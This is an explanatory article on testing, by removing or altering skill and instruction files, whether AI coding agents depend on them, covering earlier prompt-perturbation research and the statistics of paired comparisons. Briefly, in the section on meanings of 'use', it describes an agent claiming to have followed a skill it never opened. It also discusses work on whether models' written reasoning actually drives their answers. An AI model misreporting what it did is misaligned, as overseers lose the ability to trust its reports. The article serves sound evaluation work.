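# Ablation tests of whether AI agents use the skill and instruction files they load

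## Skill files, instruction files and what it means to use them

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it run commands, edit files and look things up over many steps. Developers steer agents largely by writing text for them. Some of that text describes a code repository and its conventions, and some sets out a procedure, such as how to fill in a form or release a program. An ablation is an experiment that removes or alters one part of a system to see what depends on it. In the experiments described here, researchers remove, replace or corrupt the written procedure and check whether the agent then behaves differently.

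A model takes in text and produces text. It has no memory between calls and cannot run tools, only write requests to run them, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The harness is the software that sends text to the model, carries out its requests and returns the results, repeating these steps until the work is done. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used harnesses for programming.

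A loaded procedure can influence a task only through the model's context window, which Anthropic defines as all the text a model can reference when generating a response. Anthropic compares the window to a working memory, separate from the data that trained the model. The model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and loading a procedure does not change them.

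### How a procedure reaches the model

An instruction file holds standing guidance for one repository and is usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to the AGENTS.md website, more than 60,000 open-source projects use that format. The harness loads the file before any work begins. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex looks for instruction files from the project's top folder down to the folder where the user launched it, then joins them into one prompt, with a default limit of 32 KiB. Guidance from folders closer to the launch folder comes later in the prompt and overrides earlier guidance.

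Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic describes the file's contents as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee that the model will follow them. For an action that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model does.

A skill file, usually called SKILL.md, describes a procedure for one kind of task. It has a name and a short description at the top and the instructions below. When a session starts, the harness shows the model only the name and description of each installed skill. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a skill for PDF documents. When a user's request involves a PDF form, the agent runs a command that reads the body of the skill into the context window. The body mentions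 a second file about filling in forms, and the agent opens that file as well before starting the user's task. The website of the Agent Skills open standard calls these stages discovery, activation and execution. It uses "execution" to mean that the agent follows the instructions, an assumption that an ablation test checks.

The harness can also cut skill text from the context. Codex gives its list of skills roughly 2% of the context window, and OpenAI's *Agent Skills* warns that with a very large collection, the harness shortens the descriptions and may leave some skills off the list. When a Claude Code conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary and reattaches only the first 5,000 tokens (word fragments) of each skill the agent has opened, up to 25,000 tokens in total. If the agent has opened many skills, the earlier ones can be dropped entirely.

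A third kind of text records lessons from past work, which the harness stores outside the model and puts back into the context window in a later session. In Claude Code, the model writes these notes itself, based on the user's corrections and preferences. A short index loads at the start of every conversation, and the agent opens the detailed notes when it needs them. The table shows how Claude Code handles each kind of text.

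| Text | In context from the start | Enters later | What brings it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file in the main folder | The whole file | Nothing more | The harness |
| Rule tied to certain files | Nothing | The whole rule | The harness, once the agent reads a matching file |
| Skill file | Name and description | The body, then any linked files | The agent, or a user who types the skill's name |
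| Stored lessons | The index, up to 200 lines or 25 KB | Detailed notes | The agent |

The last column matters in practice because an agent may never load a skill that is installed. In *Cortex*, Giampieri (2026) tested a tool that writes new skills and rules for Claude Code and keeps the ones that help. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a small repository built for the study. In 198 attempts at a task, skill descriptions were visible on every turn, and the agent opened none of those skills. When the harness listed a skill only after the agent had touched relevant files, the agent opened it in 28 of 66 attempts. These counts include trials of skills that Giampieri had deliberately made useless, which an agent has good reason not to open, so they are weak evidence of how often agents miss a skill they need.

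### Why people want to read these files

A skill file is a page of ordinary language that its owner can read, correct, track in version control, switch off or delete. The same is true of the notes that Claude Code stores about its user. Nobody can read a model's weights this way to learn how it will handle a software release. The Agent Skills standard lists "consistent, auditable procedures" among its purposes. Anthropic advises users to audit a skill from a less trusted source before installing it, starting by reading its files to understand what it does.

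A skill store (all the skill files, rules and written lessons available to an agent) is attractive to anyone who has to supervise the agent. If the agent's know-how is in readable files, a supervisor could learn what it will do by reading them and change what it does by editing them. But this works only if the agent's behavior depends on the files. The agent may ignore them, or it may already know everything in them.

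### An example: publishing a package

Consider an invented skill for publishing a software package, a bundle of code that other programmers install.

```
name: publish-package
description: Use when releasing a new version of this package.

1. Run the full test suite. Stop if any test fails.
2. Raise the version number.
3. Add the release to CHANGELOG.md. Put the newest release
   at the bottom. Write one line per change, like this:
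   PARSER: accept empty input ~KM
   (module in capitals, the change, reviewer's initials)
4. Tag the release with the new version number.
```

The changelog is the list of changes that users consult before they upgrade. The tag is a label in the repository's history that marks the released version of the code.

A capable model would probably run the tests, raise the version number and tag the release without any file, because public code and tutorials are full of releases done that way. Anthropic calls such built-in knowledge parametric memory. But the model has to get the changelog format from the file, because most projects put the newest release at the top and general knowledge would not lead it to the tilde and the initials.

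The agent could also copy the house format from CHANGELOG.md if that file already holds forty releases. Deleting the skill would then not remove the information. To rule this out, suppose this is the first release and the changelog is empty.

Real skills mix common practice and house rules in much the same way. *Using skills to accelerate OSS maintenance* (Sera, 2026) describes the skills that OpenAI keeps in two of its public repositories. One has the agent run the build checks and tests, which it might well do unprompted, but as six commands in an exact order. Another, for release notes, requires a one-line summary in a set style and, before version 1.0, rules out a major version jump for normal feature work. Without the file, a model would still raise the version number, but it could raise it by the wrong amount.

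### Five claims in one word

When someone says that an agent "used" the publishing skill, they may mean any of these:

- Loading: the text of the file entered the context window.
- Following: the agent's actions matched the steps in the file.
- Dependence: the behavior changes when someone changes the text and holds everything else fixed.
- Benefit: the change in behavior made the result better.
- Claimed use: the agent states that it used the file.

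Loading is the easiest to establish, since the session log records it, but an agent can load a skill without following it. The agent may open the publishing skill and run the tests, but still write the changelog in the usual style, with the newest release on top. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the documentation for skills in Claude Code, explains that when a skill seems to lose its influence after the first response, the text is usually still in the context window and the model is choosing other approaches. According to the same documentation, seeing a skill open shows that Claude found it, "not that it did what you intended".

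An agent can follow an instruction without depending on it. Suppose step 1 of a skill file says to run the test suite, and the agent runs it, but the agent also runs the suite when step 1 is deleted. A reader who compares the log with the original file will see a match and credit the file with something the model would have done without it.

Giampieri's study measured this. The repository had house rules that the model often broke without help, such as reading the current time only through the project's own clock module. One set of skills and rules raised the pass rate on new tasks covered by those rules by 66.7 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, the same files added 5.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.8 to 13.9, so the true effect could be zero. Sonnet 5 already followed most of the conventions without the files. These figures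 describe one set of files in one small repository, and both models are weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Still, the results fit the expectation that the more a model does correctly by default, the less its correct behavior shows about what it read.

Testing whether an agent depends on a file requires running it with and without that file. Anthropic recommends running each of a few realistic prompts in a fresh session, once with the skill available and once with it disabled. The session must be fresh because conversation left over from writing the skill can fill gaps in the written instructions. Even then, a difference between the two runs may be due to chance, since the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. In one of Giampieri's removal tests, the agent passed two tasks less often after the removal of a useless skill it had never opened.

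An agent can depend on a skill without benefiting from it. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with different skills and with none, keeping the model, the harness and the starting files the same. They confirmed 125 cases in which the agent failed with one skill and passed without it or with a similar one. In another 182 cases the agent passed either way, but the skill increased both running time and token use, and at least one of them more than doubled. Where overlong procedures caused the increase, the most common reason was excessive checking, with 67 cases. The publishing skill could do the same harm. On a release that only corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation, the instruction to "run the full test suite" may add an hour and change nothing in the package.

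Of the 125 failures, only 38 come from comparisons with no skill; the other 87 come from comparisons between two skills. Each pass or fail was also the result of a single run. Dong and colleagues inspected the cases by hand and discarded those with weak evidence, but some of the remaining failures may still be due to chance.

It is also hard to tell from a team's output whether skills help. Sera reports that OpenAI's two repositories merged 457 code changes from December 2025 through February 2026, up from 316 in the previous three months, and credits the skills and the setup around them with helping. They may have helped, but there is no comparison with the same months without the skills, so the increase could also be due to a better model or a busier project.

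An agent can benefit from a file without mentioning it. For example, it may write a changelog correctly because of step 3 in a skill file, but mention only the passing tests and the new tag in its closing message to the user. Someone who searched such messages for the skill's name would conclude that the agent hadn't used the skill.

An agent may also claim to have followed the publishing skill when it saw only the one-line description and never opened the body. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction between what an agent says and what results. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to summarize its current instructions to confirm which instruction files it has loaded, and also points to the session log for an audit. A correct summary is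 good evidence that the files were loaded, but it doesn't show that the agent will follow them, since an agent that can recite the changelog rule may still break it by putting the newest release at the top.

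## Earlier experiments with irrelevant and misleading prompts

Several years before skill files came into use, researchers began altering prompts to see what language models depend on. The best-known experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used short questions with a few possible answers. In several of them, models did about as well with irrelevant instructions or wrongly labeled examples as with correct ones. If the same were true of agents, a supervisor could learn little about what an agent will do from reading its skill store.

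### Instructions for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). In one example, the premise is "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet," the hypothesis is "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq," and the correct answer is no. Their main results come from the Recognizing Textual Entailment dataset, where guessing gets about half the answers right.

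They wrote more than 30 templates, which place different words around the two texts before the model answers yes or no. Some templates describe the task properly, while others describe a different task, insert an unrelated sentence or add nothing. The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. They included T0 and T0++, whose developers had trained them on hundreds of written instructions for other tasks, but none for inference.

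Most of the models first received extra training on 4 to 256 solved examples, each in the template under test. GPT-3 instead received 16 solved examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In a third setup, the models received the template but no solved examples. The table gives accuracy in percent. The T0 and GPT-3 figures are medians, and the T0++ figures are averages over the scores Webson and Pavlick list for each template.

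| Kind of template | Words between premise and hypothesis | T0 (3 billion parameters), trained on 32 examples | GPT-3, 16 examples in prompt | T0++, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" | 75.5 | 65.3 | 82.4 |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" | 74.9 | 65.0 | 73.1 |
| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" | 72.6 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
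| Irrelevant | "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds, the stock becomes too strong?" | 76.0 | 61.0 | 57.7 |
| Empty | (none) | 69.7 | below 50 | 62.3 |

After training on 32 examples, T0 did as well with a remark about fish stock as with a proper instruction. GPT-3 did about four points worse with the remark than with the instruction. Webson and Pavlick count this as no practical difference, but they ran each GPT-3 prompt only once.

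Models did worse with empty templates than with irrelevant ones, so they were not simply ignoring the template. Part of the benefit of irrelevant templates came from punctuation, since the accuracy of ALBERT and T0 fell substantially when Webson and Pavlick removed the quotation and question marks. Testing a skill file by deleting it has the same problem, because deletion removes the text's layout and length along with its content. Later experiments therefore also substitute unrelated text of the same length.

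Without examples, however, T0++ scored 25 points lower on average with irrelevant templates than with instructive ones. Webson and Pavlick stress the exceptions, such as a template that asked whether the text was grammatical. T0++ scored 78% with that template, the same as with one of the proper instructions. It would have scored 52.7% if it had judged grammar, because all the sentences are grammatical. On average, though, even this 2021 model depended heavily on the content of its instructions.

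The choice of answer words mattered more than the template. With ALBERT trained on 32 examples, reversing the answers so that "no" meant the premise implied the hypothesis lowered median accuracy by 22.2 points. T0 also learned faster from a misleading question with yes and no as answers than from a proper one with "cat" and "dog". But the templates didn't define "cat", and the model had to work out its meaning from the examples. A skill file would state what such words mean, so this result is weak evidence about whether a model follows an arbitrary rule it can read.

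In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), Webson, Loo and colleagues gave similar prompts to people. They chose misleading items for which the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers, so a single yes or no showed which task the person or model had done. People mostly did the stated task. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do the inference task anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, but its results varied widely from one prompt to another.

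Irrelevant instructions barely hindered the human participants either. When the template contained only a complaint about English grammar, they scored 79%, T0++ scored 83% and GPT-4 scored 75%. A competent reader can guess the task from two related sentences and a choice between yes and no. A model's success with an irrelevant instruction is therefore poor evidence that it cannot use a relevant one.

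Newer experiments on instruction-tuned models (models with extra training to follow instructions) still find weaknesses. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that changing the labels of multiple-choice options, for example from letters to Roman numerals, significantly lowers performance. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests small models on versions of a prompt that differ only in the opening instruction line. The rest of the prompt contains the question, the options and a requirement to answer with one letter, so a model could infer the usual task without reading the first line.

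### Worked examples with wrong labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 solved examples in each prompt and then replaced the correct answers with random ones. They tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of scoring answers, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random answers lowered performance by an average of only 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

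Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. Replacing the example questions with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and replacing the answers with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under one of the two scoring methods. Examples that no longer paired questions with answers were about as useful as no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out, and that the model has already learned which answer goes with which input. They suspected that instructions also help a model recover an ability it already has rather than teach it a new task. If so, a skill file may do little to teach a model an unfamiliar procedure.

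A reply the same year, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), showed that the averages concealed large differences between datasets. Across 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each additional percentage point of examples with wrong labels. On one hate-speech dataset, accuracy differed by about 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. The datasets that showed little effect tended to be ones where the model barely beat guessing even with correct labels. Similarly, if an agent fails a task both with and without a skill file, comparing the two results can't show whether it used the file.

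Random labels are also a weak test because they don't offer a different rule to follow. In a two-way choice, about half of them are still correct. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) instead reversed every label, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They graded the answers by the ordinary meaning of the labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

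Instruction tuning made the models better at picking up an arbitrary rule but worse at picking up one that contradicted the usual meaning of the words. When the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM, beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. When the labels were reversed, PaLM followed them often enough that its accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below the level of guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed ones. This difficulty therefore came from how the models had been trained, and later models may not have it.

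More recent studies disagree about small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) states in its full title that they cannot flip their labels. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested learned reversed labels on text-understanding tasks, including models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. Size alone therefore does not determine whether a model will follow a rule that conflicts with what it learned in training.

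Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reproduced the random-label result on six models without instruction tuning, ranging from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, but found that other changes to the labels made the models fail. The task was to decide whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. With balanced, correct labels, Qwen3-8B got 86% of the dog descriptions right. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", it got none of them right. When the labels were a mix of nonsense words, four models gave those words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. The models largely kept to the labels used in the examples, whether or not these made sense.

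Liu saw the same effect in instruction-tuned models given plain-text prompts. Putting the prompt in the usual chat format reduced the effect to 18 points in one Llama model, though the benefit varied by model family. If larger models behave at all like this, a sample output in a skill file could influence an agent separately from the rule it illustrates. For example, the publishing skill shows one changelog line ending in the reviewer's initials, KM, and an agent might copy those initials into every entry, even when someone else was the reviewer.

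### Mistakes inserted into written reasoning

The design of experiments that corrupt skill files comes from work on the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the answer depends on that reasoning, using a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue from there.

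The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Without reasoning, the model already got 96% of the easiest science questions right, but only 28% of the algebra problems. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except AQuA. Dong and colleagues later found the same dependence without benefit with skill files.

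Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, an early form of matched control, and found that this was no more accurate than giving no reasoning. Rewording the reasoning made little difference. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could more often answer without it. Giampieri's comparison of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 suggests a similar pattern for skills.

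How much a model depends on a text also varies with how the model uses that text. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes models that split a question into smaller ones and answered those first. Corrupting this decomposed reasoning changed the final answer much more often than corrupting ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

If a model's answer changes after a corruption, the model did not ignore the text, but if the answer stays the same, the model may have either ignored the text or noticed the mistake and corrected it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that models often made such corrections. They tested nine reasoning models (models trained to reason at length before answering) with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on problems that all of them could solve.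 They interrupted each model's reasoning, inserted random characters, an encyclopedia paragraph, a false fact or some other disturbance, and let the model continue eight times.

In most cases the models still reached the correct answer, and larger ones generally recovered more often. But irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning, which a comparison of final answers alone would not show. Rewording, which removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", lowered accuracy, an effect Lanham and colleagues had not seen. So for these models the wording mattered as well as the content.

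*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) still uses the method, corrupting individual reasoning steps only in cases where the model's final answer was correct. This restriction separates dependence on a step from failure at the task, but it excludes cases where the model's own reasoning led it to a wrong answer. A skill test limited to tasks the agent already passes with the file would likewise miss tasks the agent fails because of the file.

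### Whether the findings apply to skill files

The evidence does not support the broad conclusion that models make little use of what their instructions say. Results from T0++ with no examples to learn from already contradicted it, and GPT-4 often followed instructions that led away from the usual task. The evidence still supports two narrower findings, that a model can do well without an instruction when the input makes the task clear, and that a prompt's layout and sample answers can affect the result separately from its meaning.

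How much of this applies to a skill file depends on whether the agent could get the same information elsewhere. The publishing skill includes steps that a model would take anyway, such as running the tests. For those steps, the file resembles an instruction to do inference, and replacing it with a note on fish stock would probably change little. But while the changelog is empty, the agent can get the changelog format only from the file.

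The comparison is also limited because most of Webson and Pavlick's models were trained on solved examples, so they could learn the task even when the template misdescribed it. An agent gets no such training when it opens a skill file. The runs without examples are a closer comparison, and in those runs T0++ did much worse with irrelevant text.

The tilde rule for the changelog is arbitrary, like the labels "foo" and "bar", while the rule that puts the newest release at the bottom contradicts common practice, like a reversed label. The 2023 results suggest that the second rule would be harder for an instruction-tuned model to follow. However, the models in those experiments had to infer the rule from examples, and a rule stated outright may be much easier to follow. A test of the publishing skill should therefore score the two rules separately.

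*SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control devices, provides some evidence of how current agents perform without details they cannot infer. It compares nine models on requests phrased in eight styles. Leaving details unstated did far more harm than adding distracting remarks, which had little effect on most models. When details were unstated, the success rate of OpenAI's Astra fell by 36.3 points, from about 81% on requests in a standard template to 45%. Its accuracy on individual device settings fell by only 22.8 points, so it still got parts of many failed tasks right. The result shows how much a capable model's performance can drop when it loses text that was its only source for a detail, although here the missing details came from the user's request, not from a skill file, and the grading still required them.

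An agent also has more chances to recover than a model that answers yes or no. Suppose someone corrupts step 4 of the publishing skill so that it says to tag the release with the old version number. The agent may follow the step, find that the old tag already exists, and then use the new number. The finished release would look the same as one made with the correct file, and only the log would show that the agent had first tried the old number.

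## Planning a test: versions of the file, outcomes, repeats and sample size

Whether a test detects a detour like the one with the old tag depends on choices the tester makes before the first run, starting with how to alter the file.

### Versions of the file

Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that deleting a skill file also shortens the prompt. Other versions of the file keep some of its properties and change the rest. The table shows nine versions of the publishing skill, whose four steps cover the tests, version number, changelog and tag.

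| Version | The publishing skill after the change | Question | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | No skill folder at all | Does having the skill matter? | A shorter prompt; one entry fewer in the list of skills |
| Empty wrapper | Name and description above a blank body | Does the body matter? | Length; a search for the missing steps |
| Matched control | Four steps of equal length about ordering printer paper | Does the relevant content matter? | Distraction by the unrelated steps |
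| Labels only | "Tests, version, changelog, tag" | Do the details matter, or is a reminder enough? | Length; details that the model fills in from general knowledge |
| Steps shuffled | Tag first, tests last | Does the file set the order of actions? | Confusing text; an agent that restores the sensible order |
| Details corrupted | `#KM` in place of `~KM` | Does the agent take this detail from the file? | An agent that notices a conflict with other files |
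| Name swapped | The same steps under the name and description of an image-compression skill | Do the name and description matter? | An agent that never opens the skill |
| Content swapped | The publishing name above steps for compressing images | Does the agent follow the body or the name? | An agent that notices the mismatch and uses neither |
| Paraphrased | The same rules in other words | Does the wording matter? | Small shifts in meaning, emphasis or length |

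Using two altered versions of a file can separate effects that a single comparison would combine. For *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), researchers paired the real skill for each stage of data-science work with a control skill about setting up office supplies. The control had the same wrapper as the real skill and was within 1% of its length in tokens. The no-skill condition contained only the task, without a wrapper, so the gap between it and the real skill combines the effects of content and format. The gap between the real skill and the control is better evidence about content. However, the researchers decline to call the control a harmless placebo, because unrelated instructions can also change what a model does.

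A corrupted detail has to differ from what the agent would do by habit, as well as from the original. Suppose the tester changes "newest release at the bottom" to "newest release at the top". If the agent would put the newest release at the top anyway, the tester can't tell whether it followed the altered file. Replacing the tilde with a hash sign avoids this, since an agent is unlikely to write `#KM` unless it has read the altered file.

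It is hard to paraphrase a file so that only its style changes. For *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), researchers rewrote 88 skill documents in four styles, from abstract principles to checklists. They worked from a list of each skill's content and audited all 352 new files, but could not rule out differences in length, order, terminology or emphasis.

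### Getting the text in and taking it out

The tester can put the body of the skill directly into the prompt or leave the agent to open the file. The first option tests how the text affects the agent's behavior once it is in the context. The second is closer to normal use and also tests whether the skill's description leads the agent to open the file.

The number of runs a test needs depends on whether the skill's text is put directly into the agent's context or the agent has to open the file itself. Suppose a skill raises the success rate by 20 percentage points when the agent opens it, but the agent opens it in only 30% of runs. The average effect is then 6 points. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so this test needs roughly eleven times as many runs as one where the agent always sees the text. It therefore makes sense to put the text into the context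 first and, if the text has an effect, repeat the test under normal conditions.

To test an agent without the file, a tester can either delete it or tell the agent not to use it. Geng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Matter*, used an instruction because they were trying to reconstruct hidden skills from an agent's visible actions, and an outsider cannot delete a hidden file. They ran each task once unchanged and once preceded by an instruction such as "Do not use any skills." The skill stayed installed in both cases.

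Telling the agent not to use a skill is a weaker ablation than deleting the file. The model can still see the skill's name and description, the instruction may rule out other skills too, and the agent may disobey it. If the skill's body is already in the context, the instruction mainly tests whether the model can disregard something it has read. Deletion is the better choice for a tester who has access to the file.

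### What to score

Users usually care about final success, but it is weak evidence of which instructions mattered. For example, a package can install correctly even if the agent ignored the instructions for formatting its changelog. *Skill Coverage* (2026) proposes scoring single actions by rewriting each instruction in the form "When ..., the agent shall ...". One such rule would be "When the agent adds a second release to the changelog, the agent shall put it below the first." If the condition never arises in a run, the rule is not scored for that run.

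Starting the publishing skill's test with an empty changelog stops the agent from copying the house format from earlier entries. But the rule about the order of entries can't be tested with only one entry, so the task has to include two releases.

An agent's actions can change while its success stays the same. *SkillJuror* (2026) compares skills in their original layout with versions that split the material across linked files. The new layout raised the share of runs in which the agent spread its use of the skill across the task from 20.7% to 48.4%. This change appeared whether or not the agent finally succeeded.

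The strictest score is an exact match. It suits arbitrary details such as the tilde and the initials, but not free text, because two good descriptions of the same code change will rarely use identical words. The tester should choose a score in advance, because trying several and reporting the largest difference makes them more likely to report a chance result.

A test also needs a positive control, a task that the agent cannot do without the file. The tester could add an invented release code to the publishing skill and ask the agent to write it into the changelog. If the agent still succeeds after the tester removes the code, the removal failed or the code is available elsewhere. If the agent fails while the code is in the skill, the text may not be reaching the model. Passing this check shows that the setup can detect a large effect, though it may still miss a small one.

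*SKT* (2026) describes a system that generates tasks for training agents to use skills. To check each task, the system runs it with and without the skills, keeps all other settings fixed, and compares the scores. Because the system selects tasks that depend on skills, the results cannot show how often agents depend on skills in general.

One failure without the file does not establish a positive control. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code attempted each of 107 operations research tasks three times without skills. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 all three times. It solved the other 33 in some runs but not others, so a single failed run could have wrongly suggested that it needed a skill to solve them.

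### The rerun baseline

Suppose an agent publishes a correct release with probability 0.7 on every run, and a tester runs it twice, independently, with the same file. The first run passes and the second fails with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the reverse is equally likely, so the two runs disagree 42% of the time. If the tester removes the file and sees 42% of outcomes change, that alone is not evidence that the agent depends on the file.

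Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in principle makes it always choose the most likely next token, does not eliminate variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents built on Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2. The success rates of the best and worst of ten repeats of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and variation remained at temperature zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and small early differences led to different solutions.

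Average scores understate how much results vary between identical runs. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), rerunning a web agent under the same conditions changed the outcome of 12.1–14.3% of tasks, but average success moved by only 0.89–2.23 points because gains and losses largely canceled out. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports a similar rate for coding with the model M2.7 at temperature zero. Its two setups differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, yet first-attempt results differed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%).

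Another way to measure chance variation is to remove a component that cannot affect the result. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system that ranks possible rare diseases, then uses separate components to check and explain the ranking. Removing those later components cannot change the ranking, but the accuracy of the top-ranked diagnosis still shifted by 1 to 2.5 points across 624 patients because each rerun sampled the model again.

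Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out how to subtract the baseline. Their study concerned clinical agents and changes to a patient's description, but the algebra is the same for a skill file. Let p₀ be the probability of passing a task without the file and p₁ the probability with it. The expected share of pairs that disagree is

D = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)².

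The term in square brackets is the sum of the two rerun baselines, so half of it is their average. Subtracting that average from the disagreement rate leaves the square of the file's effect. If the file raises the pass probability from 0.7 to 0.9, the baselines are 42% and 18%, and their average is 30%. The squared effect adds 0.2² = 4%, so 34% of pairs should disagree.

A tester who had measured only the 42% baseline would see less disagreement than they expected from chance and might wrongly dismiss a useful file. Small effects are even easier to miss this way, because a 10-point effect adds only one percentage point of disagreement.

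The formula is exact for the expected disagreement on one task with independent pass-or-fail runs. In practice, testers often use approximations:

- They may measure the noise in one condition and assume it is the same in the others. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) makes this assumption for several conditions, including some with skills, and checks part of it with repeats.
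- They may calculate the baseline from an average pass rate. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. The average pass rate of 19.5% would imply 31% disagreement between reruns, but the variation within tasks was only about a third of what that calculation assumes, which implies roughly 11%.
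- They may use one baseline for every outcome. The clinical agent that Bellibatlu and colleagues studied most closely disagreed with itself in 2.2% of pairs about moving a patient to intensive care, but in 17.9% about caution with controlled substances.

Rerunning the original file does not show how much a harmless change of wording would alter the results. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, with llama-3.1-8b-instant, rewording prompts without changing the request produced about 58 times as much variation in scores as rerunning them. A tester who corrupts one detail should therefore also run a few faithful paraphrases of the original file for comparison.

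### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses the direction of disagreements between runs, which a simple count of disagreements discards. The tester runs each task once with the file and once without, then counts the helpful flips, where only the run with the file passes, and the harmful flips, where only the run without it passes. Statisticians call both kinds discordant pairs. If the file had no effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to be helpful or harmful, so the test calculates how often tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

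*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items. Only the first method succeeds on eight items, and only the second succeeds on one, so the net gain is (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points. Nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, with probability 20/512, or about 3.9%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. For a 7–2 split, the probability would be about 18%. These probabilities don't depend on the 11 items on which the methods agree.

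McNemar's test doesn't require a separate baseline of repeated runs, because when the file has no effect, chance disagreements are equally likely to favor either version. But real effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a skill reliably fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others, the test shows no difference, even though the skill changes the outcome of all twenty. Running each task several times with and without the skill would reveal this.

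With only five discordant pairs, the exact McNemar test cannot reach the 5% level, because even a 5–0 split has a two-sided probability of 6.25% (Schepers, Brannath and colleagues, 2026, *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*). *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect their authorization, compares conditions on 45 scenarios. If nine of those pairs were discordant, the split would have to be at least 8–1 to reach the 5% level, a difference of about 16 percentage points.

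### How many pairs

Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. The usual formula for the number of pairs N, at 80% power and the two-sided 5% level, is

N = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²,

where ψ is the expected share of discordant pairs and δ is the true difference in success rates. Suppose 20% of pairs are discordant and the file raises success by 5 points. Then ψ = 0.20, δ = 0.05 and N is about 626. Such a test would produce around 78 helpful and 47 harmful flips. A simpler version in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses the same variance in both terms and gives about 620.

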